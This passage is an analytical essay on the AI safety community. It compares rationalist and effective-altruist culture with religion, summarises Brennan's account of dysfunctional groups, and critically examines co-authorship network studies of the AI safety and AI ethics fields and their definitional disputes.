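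In Singler's view, people use apocalyptic talk to express anxiety, criticise the present and call others to act, and she does not treat it simply as error. Farsight's *Deus in Machina*, an interview with her, makes the related point that ideas about transcendence and the end of the world are older than computing, and that people draw on them when they try to understand AI.

### Which features are religious?

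Much of the first-hand description of the Bay Area rationalists comes from reporters. Religion News Service's *At Bay Area's Secular Solstice, Rationalists grapple with AI doomsday* describes a gathering of nearly 500 people in a Berkeley music hall on 6 December 2025. A choir sang, and the lights dimmed as the speeches grew darker. Raymond Arnold, who invented the holiday in 2011, told the audience, "I don't think we're gonna make it." The lights then came back up, and the evening ended with a song about leaving Earth for the stars.

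Ritual of this kind is where rationalist groups most resemble a religion, and the organisers borrowed it on purpose. Arnold, a former Catholic, has described himself as a "village priest". Religion News Service's *Hacking the good from religion at a secular solstice* (2018) reports that people at a New York solstice said they wanted to "hack into the good of religion". Other atheists do similar things. Joseph Blankholm's *The Secular Paradox* draws on several years of fieldwork among American nonbelievers to explain why being secular can feel so religious, according to his page at UC Santa Barbara.

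Other supposed signs of religion, such as the belief that the end is near, are much more widespread. Campaigners against nuclear weapons have feared a sudden end without belonging to a religion, and at the 2025 solstice the safety researcher Robert Miles read an adaptation of C. S. Lewis's 1948 essay about living with the threat of nuclear war. The hope of resurrection is more distinctive. Another speaker that evening described the cryogenic preservation of a dead friend, which comes close to a secular form of that hope.

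The idea that an elite can save everyone is common in politics and war. *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion* (The New York Times, 2025) quotes Sonia Joseph, an AI researcher who spent a summer at Lighthaven, the rationalists' conference centre in Berkeley. She said, "All of this feels mythic," and drew a comparison with the Manhattan Project, a weapons programme. Revolutionary parties have also believed that a few disciplined people could decide everyone's future.

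Rationalist groups, like religions, have founding texts. A group meets at Lighthaven every Tuesday to discuss the Sequences, Yudkowsky's essays on how to think better. "Religion is text and story and ritual," the theologian Ilia Delio told The New York Times, and she thought all three applied to the rationalists. But that definition would also fit a Marxist reading circle with songs and martyrs. A better test is whether readers may say that the text is wrong, and on LessWrong they can do so in the comments.

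Conversion stories about rationalists and effective altruists are easy to find. The New Atlantis' *Rational Magic* follows a man who lost his Christian faith in what he described as almost a mystical experience and later ran a rationalist reading group. Joseph found the community at 14 through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story. UCLA's *Putting Rational Compassion* describes an anthropology doctoral project that treats effective altruism as a movement for converting donors. Vegans and socialists tell similar stories about a book or argument that changed their lives.

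Some religions reveal their deeper teachings only to initiates. Gleiberman's Trojan horse argument implies that effective altruism does something similar, and Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* reports that her dissertation distinguishes a "public-facing" effective altruism from an inward-facing core. But political parties also campaign on their most popular policies, so the practice is not specific to religion.

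Rationalists have shared houses in Berkeley, New York and Boston, as students and members of communes do. In the Bay Area, high rents are an ordinary reason to do so. The financial demands are closer to those of a religion. Many effective altruists pledge at least a tenth of their income to charity until they retire, which Singler calls a form of secular tithing. The pledge is not legally binding, but members encourage one another to keep it.

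How religious the community looks depends heavily on the definition. Geraci uses the historian David Chidester's definition of religion as working out what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. Anyone who thinks seriously about machines more intelligent than people would probably count as religious under it. According to The Nation's review of Tara Isabella Burton's *Strange Rites*, Burton finds meaning, purpose, community and ritual in fan fiction, the wellness industry and social activism as well as techno-utopianism. We learn little about AI safety in particular from a definition this broad.

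Some critics use the comparison mainly to condemn. Grba (2025) writes of infantile fantasies of omnipotence and immortality in *Insidious Imaginaries*, which surveys published work and includes no fieldwork. Greg Epstein, a Harvard chaplain who watched the movements grow on campus for a decade, told The New York Times that cultish religions make people ignore present problems for the sake of "some fantastical future". But the two sides disagree about whether this future is fantastical.

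### Brennan on groups that went wrong

Ozy Brennan, who criticised the TESCREAL acronym, is a rationalist and was master of ceremonies at the solstice before Arnold's. For *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), Brennan interviewed ten people connected to various groups around the community, and others who knew its early years. Some were Brennan's exes or former clients. They probably spoke more openly than they would have to a stranger, though a stranger might have been more critical of the community. Brennan calls the groups "dysfunctional" to avoid arguing over the word "cult".

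Black Lotus was a camp at the Burning Man festival. Its leader used ideas from a role-playing game and taught that everyone acts from hidden selfish motives. One former member considered this teaching more harmful than the sexual boundary violations or the pressure to take drugs, because it took so long to trust people again. Leverage Research tried to develop a complete theory of psychology. Its researchers spent many hours examining one another's minds, and some came to believe that harmful mental processes, which they called demons, could pass from person to person. Brennan's interviewees did not blame any single leader there, and in the worst teams people both suffered and inflicted abuse.

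The most useful comparison is with Benton House, an early rationalist group house that turned out well. Mike Blume arrived there depressed and unemployed, and he got out of bed each morning believing that the future of the universe depended on his learning to program. He found a programming job and recovered. A group can therefore have vulnerable members, a shared house and a belief in saving the world without being harmful.

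Brennan thinks much of the difference between the harmful groups and the others came from how members spent their days. People at Benton House learned to drive, wrote and looked for work. Members of the harmful groups held tense conversations about one another's motives for as long as ten hours. At Leverage, the teams with a practical project, such as launching a cryptocurrency, did better than those that studied the mind. A practical project can visibly fail, which gives the people working on it a reason to correct their beliefs.

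Isolation made things worse. Leverage gave many researchers work, housing, friends and therapy, so leaving meant losing all of them, and teams kept their research secret even from one another. Brennan also blames two habits that rationalists admire, acting on the full implications of a belief and breaking ordinary rules to reach a goal. Fear of AI led people who could not get a job preventing extinction to attach themselves to any project that seemed to help, or to try desperately to fix whatever in themselves was holding them back.

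Most interviewees insisted that beliefs were the core of the problem, whereas many academics who study such groups give more weight to threats, exhaustion and manipulation. The interviewees saw these groups first-hand, but they also belong to a culture that explains behaviour by ideas. The contrast with Benton House also has a weakness, since a group may start talking obsessively about itself because it is already in trouble.

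The most notorious case is the Zizians, a loose group of vegan anarchists. Outsiders named them after the blogger Ziz LaSota, but they reject the name and deny having a leader. Brennan reports that they have been linked to six violent deaths. Federal prosecutors have connected them with persons of interest in the killings of a landlord in California, a Border Patrol agent in Vermont and the parents of one member in Pennsylvania. Brennan found no former members to interview and calls any account of life inside the group speculative. Brennan's own explanation is that they believed a theory of decision-making on which one should always escalate when threatened. The man accused of killing the landlord seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading the blog, so daily control by a leader is unlikely to explain his alleged crime.

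Nobody knows what share of rationalists have belonged to such groups. Brennan counts "perhaps half a dozen" groups with very strange beliefs, some apparently harmless, but gives no membership figures. If six groups had 25 members each, an invented number, their 150 members would equal 5 per cent of the roughly 3,000 people who answered LessWrong's 2016 survey. They would be a smaller share of everyone who reads the forum and probably a larger share of rationalists in Berkeley. One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, only more interesting to read about. Testing this would require comparing rates of abuse among rationalists with those in other groups of young people who live and work together.

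### Social pressure and the weight of evidence

A rationalist could accept every similarity to religion and correctly reply that the similarities concern the community's style, not the evidence about AI. Anyone who tries to refute the fear of AI by calling it a religion commits the genetic fallacy again.

But the reply does not settle whether members weigh the evidence well. Brennan observes that an easy way to make someone believe nonsense is to introduce them to four people who already believe it and keep the critics away. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a newcomer gives a claim a 10 per cent chance (odds of 1 to 9), and that one informed person's agreement should double the odds. If four people reached their views independently, their agreement would raise the odds to 16 to 9, or 64 per cent. If three of them copied the fourth, the odds should rise only to 2 to 9, or 18 per cent.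 A newcomer who mistakes the copied opinions for independent ones will be far too confident, even if everyone is sincere.

A leader can also choose which opinions a doubter hears. When a member of Black Lotus objected to the leader's behaviour, the leader would consult several followers and send one who took his side to talk to the objector. If each of four followers had only a 25 per cent chance of agreeing with him, the chance that at least one would agree is 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68 per cent. The objector would hear from that follower and not learn what the other three thought.

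The wider community is much more open than that. Anna Tchetchetkine, who works in policy at Google and directs the solstice choir, told Religion News Service that she was less "doomy" than Arnold. A small minority of the audience said the 2025 event had alienated or annoyed them. Subtler pressure could still matter where friends, landlords and employers often belong to the same circle. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew people in both Leverage and the Zizians, told Brennan that rationalists distrust ordinary experts but "do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities."

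There is little evidence on how strong this pressure is. For *The Seeker's Game*, a visitor to Berkeley in February 2023 asked effective altruists which opinions they found hard to voice and what they thought of the dominant narratives there, but formally interviewed fewer than ten people. A better study would ask newcomers to estimate AI risk before they moved to Berkeley and again a year later, each time both anonymously and in front of colleagues. A gap between the anonymous and public answers would suggest pressure. Brennan advises members to check an argument themselves or discuss it with someone they did not meet through the group.

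## Who writes papers with whom: AI safety and AI ethics

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied how far AI safety and AI ethics have grown apart. They built a co-authorship network, linking researchers who have written a paper together, and concluded that there is a "schism" between the fields. Their data show a separation, but it is less clear than they suggest.

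### Sorting the papers

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers presented between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences, nine on machine learning or language processing and three on AI ethics or security. They listed 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", "jailbreaking" and "interpretability", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias", "facial recognition" and "hate speech". A search for these terms found 11,831 papers. Many had little to do with either field, so they used a language model to select, from the titles and abstracts, the 6,442 papers whose main topic was safety or ethics. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions. One agreed with 91 per cent of them and the other with 94 per cent.

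The terms also determined which side a paper belonged to:

safety score = safety terms matched ÷ (safety terms matched + ethics terms matched)

A paper with a score of 1 counted as pure safety, a paper with a score of 0 as pure ethics, and anything in between as mixed. This gave 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. Each author also received a score, calculated the same way from all their papers combined.

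Roytburg and Miller then removed everyone with only one paper, which left 4,564 of the 20,690 authors. An author with one paper takes that paper's label and has co-authors only on that paper, so including them would make the sides look more separate than they are.

### How many ties stay on one side

Homophily is the tendency of people to form ties with others like themselves. The simplest measure is the share of ties that join two people with the same label, but this share means little unless it is compared with the share expected by chance. Suppose there are ten safety authors and ten ethics authors. They form 190 possible pairs, of which 45 are within safety and 45 within ethics. If people chose co-authors at random, about 47 per cent of ties (90/190) would be within a side. If 40 of 50 actual ties are within a side, the share is 80 per cent and homophily is strong.

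In the real network, 83.1 per cent of co-authorship ties joined two authors on the same side. Of the ties involving safety authors, 73.5 per cent were with other safety authors, and the equivalent figure for ethics authors was 68.2 per cent. The overall figure is higher because a tie between the sides counts against both groups but only once in the total. Each tie has two ends, and these percentages imply that safety authors hold about 55 per cent of all the ends. If everyone kept the same number of ties but chose partners at random, about half of ties (0.55² + 0.45²) would stay on one side. The observed 83 per cent is far higher, and Roytburg and Miller found that randomised networks almost never came close to it.

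Some of this gap comes from the labelling, however. Suppose researchers don't care which side their co-authors are on. Each writes two papers with different teams, and a coin toss decides whether each paper is about safety or ethics. An author whose papers are on the same topic gets that label, and another coin toss decides the label of an author with one of each. Two people who wrote a safety paper together then each have a 75 per cent chance of the safety label, so they share a label with probability 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5 per cent. Shuffling the authors' labels, one of the tests Roytburg and Miller used, would put the chance level at 50 per cent and make the other 12.5 points look like a preference. Teams that stay together make the problem worse, because people who write all their papers together always have the same label. A fairer test would shuffle the papers' labels and then work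 out the authors' labels again. The gap may well survive that test, but it would probably be smaller.

Of the 4,564 authors in the network, 51 per cent had a mixed record. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author can't have written a paper together, because it would count in both their records and make at least one of them mixed, so every tie between the sides must involve a mixed author. But the three published percentages are consistent only if the calculation used two categories, so Roytburg and Miller seem to have assigned the mixed authors to one side or the other. Their paper doesn't explain how. It describes the 83 per cent as ties between people "exclusively focused" on one field, which can hardly be right, because the figure for such people would be 100 per cent by definition.

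Half the regular authors have used terms from both lists, so the field does not look deeply divided. If every author had written exactly two papers on randomly chosen topics, 59 per cent would have used terms from both (1 − 0.446² − 0.459²), which is only a little higher than the real figure. But many authors have written more than two papers, which gives them more chances to use both sets of terms, so authors specialise more than this comparison suggests.

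The lists of terms are debatable too. "Hate speech" is an ethics term, but the language model's instructions gave a method for making chatbots produce less harmful content as an example of safety research. "Explainability" is a safety term, though many people study it to help rejected loan applicants understand the decision. "AI regulation" is an ethics term even when the regulation is meant to prevent a catastrophe. The labels therefore partly reflect which words researchers use, and two groups can use different words for much the same subject.

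### Paths and bridges

Path length is the number of steps between two people in the network. If Ann has written with Bob and Bob with Carol, Ann is two steps from Carol. Roytburg and Miller also used a weighted version in which people who work together often are closer, so that two joint papers make a distance of a half and four make a quarter. By that measure too, safety and ethics authors tended to be further from each other than from their own colleagues, although the averages were similar. The simpler count gives the percentage of pairs who can reach each other within a given number of steps:

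| Pair of authors | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in safety | 4.1% | 23.6% | 40.0% |
| Both in ethics | 2.3% | 15.0% | 29.5% |
| One in each | 1.8% | 16.9% | 33.8% |

At three steps, pairs of authors from different fields are the least connected. At five steps, an ethics author is more likely to reach a safety author than another ethics author. Roytburg and Miller stress that the cross-field figure, 16.9 per cent, is well below the 21.5 per cent they would expect if the labels were random. But the figure for two ethics authors is even lower, at 15.0 per cent, so a figure below the random expectation does not by itself show a schism between the fields. It seems more likely that ethics researchers work in small groups with few links to anyone. By seven steps, the difference between cross-field pairs and the average for pairs within a field is no longer statistically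 significant.

The study's other main claim is that the two fields depend on very few people to connect them. To measure this, Roytburg and Miller found the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors and counted how many ran through the authors with the most co-authors. The top 1 per cent, about 46 people, were on 58.0 per cent of the paths, and the top 5 per cent, about 228 people, on 88.1 per cent. (The abstract attributes more than 85 per cent of the bridging links to 5 per cent of *papers*, but the published results are for authors.)

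These figures are close to what chance would produce. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels, the top 5 per cent were still on 86.4 per cent of the paths. People with many co-authors lie on most of the short routes between any two groups, so the concentration is almost entirely a feature of the whole network and is little evidence about safety and ethics in particular.

Roytburg and Miller also call the connections fragile, because after they removed the 100 best-connected authors, none of the paths ran through the top 1 per cent. The same happened in both kinds of randomised network. The rise in homophily is better evidence. It went from 83.1 to 90.7 per cent when they removed the 400 best-connected authors, about 9 per cent of the total, who evidently account for more than their share of the collaboration between AI safety and AI ethics.

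A second network, which links papers that share an author, looks less divided. In this network, 71.2 per cent of links joined papers in the same field, and only 46.5 per cent of the links from safety papers led to other safety papers. Roytburg and Miller attribute this to a few people who publish in both fields and so connect whole clusters of papers.

### Who is missing

The study covers only conference papers, which leaves out journals, company reports, preprints and the forums where much of the writing about catastrophic risk appears. The two main conferences on AI ethics supplied 1,349 of the 6,442 papers, while the nearest equivalent for safety, a conference on secure machine learning, supplied 112.

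Most of the safety authors here are probably engineers who make models more robust or study how they work. *Whose Safety?* found that papers from a similar set of conferences hardly mention catastrophic risk. Someone who protects image classifiers from attack would seldom write a paper with a lawyer who studies hiring software, even if they agreed about everything. Roytburg and Miller suppose that disagreements about which risks matter explain the separation, but a list of co-authors can't show why people don't work together. Running the same analysis on two fields with no quarrel, such as computer vision and speech recognition, would help. If 83 per cent of their ties also stayed within one field, the figure would reflect ordinary specialisation.

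### Who is distracting whom?

The two fields certainly disagree, whether or not this affects who writes papers together. Many people in AI ethics say that fear of future catastrophes diverts talent, money and attention from people AI is harming now, who often belong to marginalised groups. Roytburg and Miller call this "deferred justice", because fairness has to wait until someone has dealt with a speculative danger.

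A broader definition of safety does not satisfy every critic. In a November 2023 speech, Kamala Harris said that governments must address threats to individuals and communities as well as to humanity. Chen (2023), policy director of the research institute Data & Society, complained in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* that even this speech "firmly anchored policymaking to 'safe AI'".

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the distraction charge in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments on how different portrayals of AI's dangers affect what people worry about. DIZH, a digital research initiative in Zurich, reports that more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain took part. Participants remained very concerned about present problems even after reading dramatic warnings. Hoes told the University of Zurich that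 discussion of long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to current ones.

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a LessWrong post, takes this as proof that the distraction claim is false. It points out that Hoes had dismissed the long-term worry as "sci-fi doom" when announcing the result, so she was hardly biased towards the safety side. That is a good reason to trust the experiments, but they only tested what the public worries about. People can worry about two things at once, but newspapers have limited front-page space and ministers have limited time. Whether safety research takes money from AI ethics depends on where that money would otherwise have gone. If Coefficient Giving stopped funding alignment research, it might well spend the money on global health or animal welfare rather than AI ethics.

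The safety side also criticizes AI ethics. When asked about surveillance, Max Tegmark answered that other issues won't matter if everyone is dead, which implies that AI ethics is the distraction. Engineers also complain that demands for "justice" or "inclusivity" are too vague to build into a system. That is true of some recommendations, but researchers have devised many exact measures of fairness, and some demands, such as a ban on facial recognition, are not addressed to engineers.

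*Alignment and Safety Part One*, another LessWrong post, argues that the Trump administration and the technology industry have tied "AI safety" to "wokeness" and used the association to dismiss fears about unemployment, killer robots and extinction. According to the post, this was easier because early safety work on language models had concentrated on racial and gender bias. On this account, the two fields' shared name has harmed people who worry about catastrophe. Many in AI ethics believe it has harmed them too, because it lets a company that has tested its model for bioweapons call it safe.

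*What does it mean for an AGI to be safe*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses a very narrow definition of safety. It counts an AGI as "safe" if deploying it carries at most a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. This follows Yudkowsky's view that avoiding near-certain extinction is the difficult part. An AGI that discriminated against every Black job applicant in the world would still count as safe, and so would one with a 40 per cent chance of killing everyone. The definition is useful shorthand among people who expect catastrophe, but a regulator could not use it.

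### What should "AI safety" mean?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the term "AI safety" should cover both sides' concerns. They define the field broadly, as work to prevent harm of any kind, and defend this definition against two narrower ones. One limits the field to future catastrophes, and the other makes it a branch of safety engineering, which identifies hazards in systems such as aircraft and works out how to reduce them.

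They ask which definition best explains why existing safety research belongs together, and which would do most to reduce harm. They argue that a definition based on catastrophe fails to explain the grouping, because most technical safety research consists of experiments on present models and applies to many kinds of risk. For example, a language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained both. A definition based on engineering fails because it excludes philosophical work, such as arguments about whether an intelligent machine would seek power.

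They say a field that judges every project by the harm it would prevent will prevent more harm than one that rules out some projects in advance. This is nearly true by definition, but funders and reviewers can't measure how much harm a project will prevent, and an unpopular subject may do better with its own conference than as a small part of a large one. Cardiologists and cancer specialists, for example, both try to reduce harm from disease but hold separate meetings.

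People who fear extinction from AI may worry that work on preventing it would lose priority in the larger field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that this work would keep its priority if it deserved it, but would no longer get priority automatically. They suspect that it doesn't deserve priority.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini have a stronger argument about gatekeeping. If AI safety is defined by its concern with future systems, two teams could run the same experiment on the same model, and only the team that mentioned future systems would count as doing AI safety. Researchers who mention them mostly accept the catastrophic view already, so whether they count would depend on their beliefs instead of their results. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want conferences to accept both kinds of research and companies to merge their ethics and safety teams. But their own definition still excludes questions about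 who may legitimately hold power over AI and about justice for people it has already harmed, so much of AI ethics would remain a separate subject.

Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that neither side uses the word "safety" in its original sense. Concept creep is a psychologists' term for the gradual widening of what words for harm mean. "Bullying", for example, once meant repeated, deliberate aggression by more powerful children, and now includes adults shunning a colleague. For safety engineers, a safe system is one without unacceptable risk to human health, property or the environment. Fearnley and Habli argue that, with AI, the word has spread outwards to systemic injustice and existential risk, and downwards to milder harms such as those to mental wellbeing. They don't say whether this is progress. Extinction is an odd example of a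 new kind of harm, since engineers have always counted deaths, but it does differ from crashes in that engineers have no past cases to learn from.

*AI Safety for Everyone* reviewed 383 papers and sorted them into eight groups. The largest group was about systems that fail when their data contain noise or unusual cases. The few papers directly about existential risk were in the smallest group, on undesirable behaviour. The review warns that presenting AI safety as a project to prevent extinction may put off researchers who have other reasons for working on it, mislead the public about what the field does, and make people who doubt the extinction argument resist safety measures in general.

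The result is broad partly because the search was broad. The reviewers looked for AI papers containing words that began with "safe", "robust" or "align", and many engineers who make classifiers more robust have probably never thought of themselves as part of a safety community. The reviewers excluded papers that gave no clear safety motive, but they also left out the forums and most preprints, where much of the work on existential risk appears, and their search ended in November 2023. The review is therefore good evidence that researchers use "AI safety" more widely in the literature, but weaker evidence about the people who call themselves the AI safety community.

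### Four ways to respond

The researchers who wrote that review returned to the dispute in March 2026. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, distinguish four ways in which people deal with it:

- **Radical confrontation** is an attempt to discredit the other side. It can expose hidden assumptions and show who has power, but it often turns into personal attacks that drive newcomers away.
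- **Disengagement** is a refusal to discuss the disagreement, for instance by saying that everyone should concentrate on the technical work. It keeps the peace but leaves caricatures of both sides uncorrected.
- **Compartmentalised coexistence** is sharing a conference or a committee without working together. One group takes fairness, the other takes alignment, and nobody studies how the two affect each other.
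- **Critical bridging** combines open argument about differences with joint work where the two sides' interests meet, such as testing a model together or drafting a common standard.

The categories are useful for describing what people do, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh don't count how often each occurs. They also define critical bridging partly by its good results, so their preference for it follows partly from the definition. An attempt at bridging can easily become coexistence. For example, Roytburg and Miller presented their study at a conference that the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI set up to bring the fields together, but they note that its call for papers tended to put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

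Bridging AI safety and AI ethics could mean connecting the two communities, reconciling their moral and political views, or finding problems that both want to solve. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh chose the third, partly because the first two would need sociological and anthropological research that hardly exists for AI ethics. They compared 1,770 papers from the two main ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers, mostly from the websites of 35 laboratories and from individual researchers. They classified each paper as ethics or safety by its source, not its vocabulary. One of the two researchers then read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three risks and three remedies from long lists.

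Both fields study misleading benchmarks, opaque training data, weak governance, malicious use and models that nobody can interpret, but often with different aims. Ethics researchers tend to want explanations that help someone challenge a decision after a system has failed, while safety researchers want to understand a model well enough to prevent the failure. Each field also did some work that had almost no counterpart in the other. Safety papers rarely involved the people a system affects in designing it, and ethics papers did not examine language models' written reasoning for signs of trouble.

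The two sets of papers have also become more similar in wording over the years, mainly because safety papers have moved towards ethics. The fields may be converging, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that the similarity may also come from more researchers using AI to write, which makes all papers sound alike.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh hope that work on shared problems will eventually bring the two communities together. Roytburg and Miller's results give some reason for doubt. They found few ties between the fields despite a large overlap in subject matter, and concluded that the barriers were mostly social and institutional. If so, identifying common problems won't be enough without jobs, grants and reviewers that reward people for working across the two fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge this, and ask whether joint doctoral programmes or shared standards for peer review would help.

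They also accept that some conflicts have no shared solution, and that confrontation may be better than a compromise that only makes a company look responsible. Whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, is a possible example. Publishing them lets outsiders check the model for bias, but also lets anyone remove the safeguards that keep it from helping to build weapons. Researchers from both fields could agree on these facts and still disagree about whether to publish.

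## Who writes papers with whom inside AI safety

Roytburg and Miller treated AI safety as one side of a divide, while *What holds AI safety together?* (2026) looks at collaboration inside it. Anna Thieser and another doctoral student in social science at Columbia University drew co-authorship maps of the field, posted them on LessWrong and asked readers to check them. They think AI safety resembles a "trading zone" more than a unified field, with universities, companies and non-profits exchanging what they need but staying independent.

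The students wanted the papers that people in AI safety consider canonical, so they chose them by hand. They started with landmark papers, followed discussions on X, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and searched Google Scholar for prominent researchers. They then compared their selection with four reading lists: LessWrong's best posts on AI safety, the materials recommended by the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, a Harvard syllabus, and the references in a textbook by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. They ended up with 200 papers from 2015 to 2025, by 1,815 authors at 363 institutions.

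### How much a tie counts

On the map of people, each paper links every pair of its authors. The strength of each link is 1/√(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of authors, so a link counts 1 on a two-author paper and 0.5 on a five-author paper. The students call this "Newman's weighting", but the physicist Mark Newman proposed 1/(*n* − 1) in *Who is the best connected scientist?*. He imagined scientists dividing their time equally among their co-authors, so each joint paper adds 1 to an author's total link strength, however many people wrote it. With the square root, it adds √(*n* − 1).

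| Authors on the paper | Each tie, students' formula | Each tie, Newman's formula | Author's total, students' formula | Author's total, Newman's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 1 |
| 17 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 4 | 1 |
| 101 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10 | 1 |

The students wanted to stop papers with many authors from dominating the network, but their formula only partly does so. This matters because AI safety papers have long author lists. The collection has more than nine different authors for every paper, whereas Newman found an average of 2.2 authors per paper in a computer science database from the late 1990s. Only particle physics, with its huge experimental teams, came close to nine.

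The formula's effect on the results depends on whether the students used it to measure distance, which they don't explain in their post. If they did, and treated distance as the inverse of strength as Newman did, two people who wrote a 101-author paper together are 10 units apart with the students' formula and 100 with Newman's. Large papers would then provide many more shortcuts across the students' map. If the students counted each tie as one step, the formula changes how the map looks but not who is central.

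On the map of institutions, a paper with *a* authors from one institution and *b* from another creates a tie of strength ln(1 + *ab*). Five authors from each side give ln 26, or 3.26, while nine from one and one from the other give ln 10, or 2.30. The students reasoned that a collaboration is stronger when it has more points of contact. But the tie also grows with the number of authors, so fifty company employees and one professor would give ln 51, or 3.93, more than the evenly divided team of ten.

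### The people who connect the field

Over 95 per cent of the authors belong to a single component, which means that a chain of co-authors connects any two of them. The students take this as a sign of a densely connected community. The share is only slightly higher than in other fields. Most of the sciences Newman studied had 80 to 90 per cent of their authors in one component, and biomedicine had 93 per cent. The students' search method probably raised the figure, because papers found by searching for one prominent researcher are already connected through that researcher.

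The students measured each person's betweenness centrality, the number of shortest paths between pairs of other people that pass through them, to find out who connected the network. Suppose two teams of five have never worked together, but Dana has written one paper with each. All 25 shortest paths between the teams go through Dana, which gives Dana a high score after only two papers. Newman regarded people with high scores as controlling the flow of information between others.

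University and company authors form distinct clusters on the co-authorship map, and the people who connect them have often worked in more than one place. Fewer than 10 per cent of authors had several affiliations across their papers, but they made up over 60 per cent of the authors above the 75th percentile for betweenness. Most had changed jobs in mid-career, rather than going into industry as graduate students after their first publications. Academics were also over-represented among authors with high betweenness.

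These percentages can't both be right if a quarter of the authors are above the 75th percentile, because 60 per cent of that quarter is about 272 people, while a tenth of all 1,815 authors is only 181. The likely explanation is that most authors score zero. Someone with just one paper in the collection is never a go-between, because that paper links all its authors directly. If more than three-quarters of authors score zero, the 75th percentile is also zero, and the group above it is everyone with a score above zero, about 300 people at most.

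If so, the finding is weaker than it looks. Authors need at least two papers to score above zero, and usually to show a change of affiliation, so the comparison partly separates people with several papers from people with one. The students say the pattern holds at every threshold they tried, but a higher threshold also tends to pick out people with more papers. A fairer test would compare researchers who changed employers with researchers who wrote as many papers but stayed where they were.

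The map also combines eleven years of papers. A researcher who wrote with university colleagues in 2017 and company colleagues in 2024 connects the two groups on the map, even if they lost contact with the university long ago. Newman used only five years of papers, partly so that the network would change little over the period.

### Universities at the centre, companies at the edge

For institutions, the students used eigenvector centrality, which gives an institution a high score if its partners have high scores. It can be calculated by giving every institution a score of 1, replacing each score with the sum of its partners' scores, rescaling the results, and repeating until the scores settle. An institution can therefore score higher with three well-connected partners than with ten that have no other partners.

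Elite universities dominate this ranking. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced the most papers but ranked much lower, and the students conclude that the companies' research is insular. This is plausible, because a paper written entirely inside a company adds to its output without connecting it to other institutions. But a company that wrote every paper with a different small non-profit would also rank low, even though it wouldn't be insular. The share of each company's papers with an outside author would be a better measure of insularity.

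The companies appear to collaborate with researchers elsewhere on conference papers. Three leading machine learning conferences accepted about 2,300 safety papers between 2019 and 2026. Google DeepMind staff wrote or co-wrote 107 of them but led only 42, so people elsewhere led about three-fifths of those papers. The companies may be more insular in the research they publish themselves.

The students' last measure, assortativity, shows whether institutions tend to work with others of the same kind. Newman, in *Mixing patterns in networks*, defines it as:

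assortativity = (share of ties within a type − share expected by chance) ÷ (1 − share expected by chance)

Assortativity is 0 if partners mix at random and 1 if every tie stays within a type. Newman calculated 0.62 for race among sexual partners in a San Francisco study, and 0.59 for American college football teams, which mostly play others in their own conference. The students' figure is 0.087, apparently for types of institution. If universities had 50 per cent of the ends of ties, companies 30 per cent and non-profits 20 per cent (invented numbers), random mixing would put 38 per cent of ties within a type (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²), and an assortativity of 0.087 would raise that to only 43 per cent. Roytburg and Miller's figures for the gap between safety and ethics come to about 0.66 on the same scale, although their labelling accounts for some of that.

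The students describe dense clusters of similar institutions with ties between them, and say this pattern fits neither a unified field nor a set of separate but overlapping communities. But such clusters should produce a clearly positive assortativity. One would expect a value near zero in a unified field, where researchers pay little attention to what kind of institution a colleague works for.

The two maps may conflict because they treat in-house research differently. If 20 people at one company write a paper together, they add 190 ties between company authors to the map of people and none to the map of institutions. The companies would then look clearly separate on the map of people but hardly at all on the map of institutions.

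### What readers objected to

Several readers thought 200 papers were too few. One said that the training scheme MATS had contributed to about 185 papers, and expected the collection to grow to 400 or 500 if the students added the papers listed by MATS and similar organisations. MATS now counts more than 215 publications in four years. Another reader said that using reading lists had built a particular idea of the canon into the results, and suggested studying citations as well. About 5,000 papers cite "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", one of the 200.

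Broader definitions of AI safety also change which institutions rank highest. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from ETO, a research-data project at Georgetown University, used a machine learning model to find articles that might reasonably count as AI safety. It found about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023, and Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford produced the most.

The most damaging objection to the map is that fellowship schemes may make universities look more important than they are. MATS pairs early-career researchers with mentors from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. If a doctoral student writes a paper with an Anthropic mentor and lists a university as their affiliation, the map shows a tie between the university and Anthropic. MATS, which brought them together, may not appear, and the university becomes more central through a collaboration it did not arrange. Adding the missing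 fellowship papers would probably make the companies look less insular too, since many of the mentors work there.

Thieser agreed that the universities' central position might be an artefact of this kind, and said the students would check how many authors with several affiliations were mentors or fellows. She also accepted that they should try a larger, less selective collection. But the students had worried that choosing papers by keyword would distort the picture of a fragmented, interdisciplinary field, a reasonable concern given how debatable Roytburg and Miller's word lists are. They had decided against citations because it is hard to adjust for a paper's age and a citation can mean many things, whereas co-authors have publicly agreed to work together.

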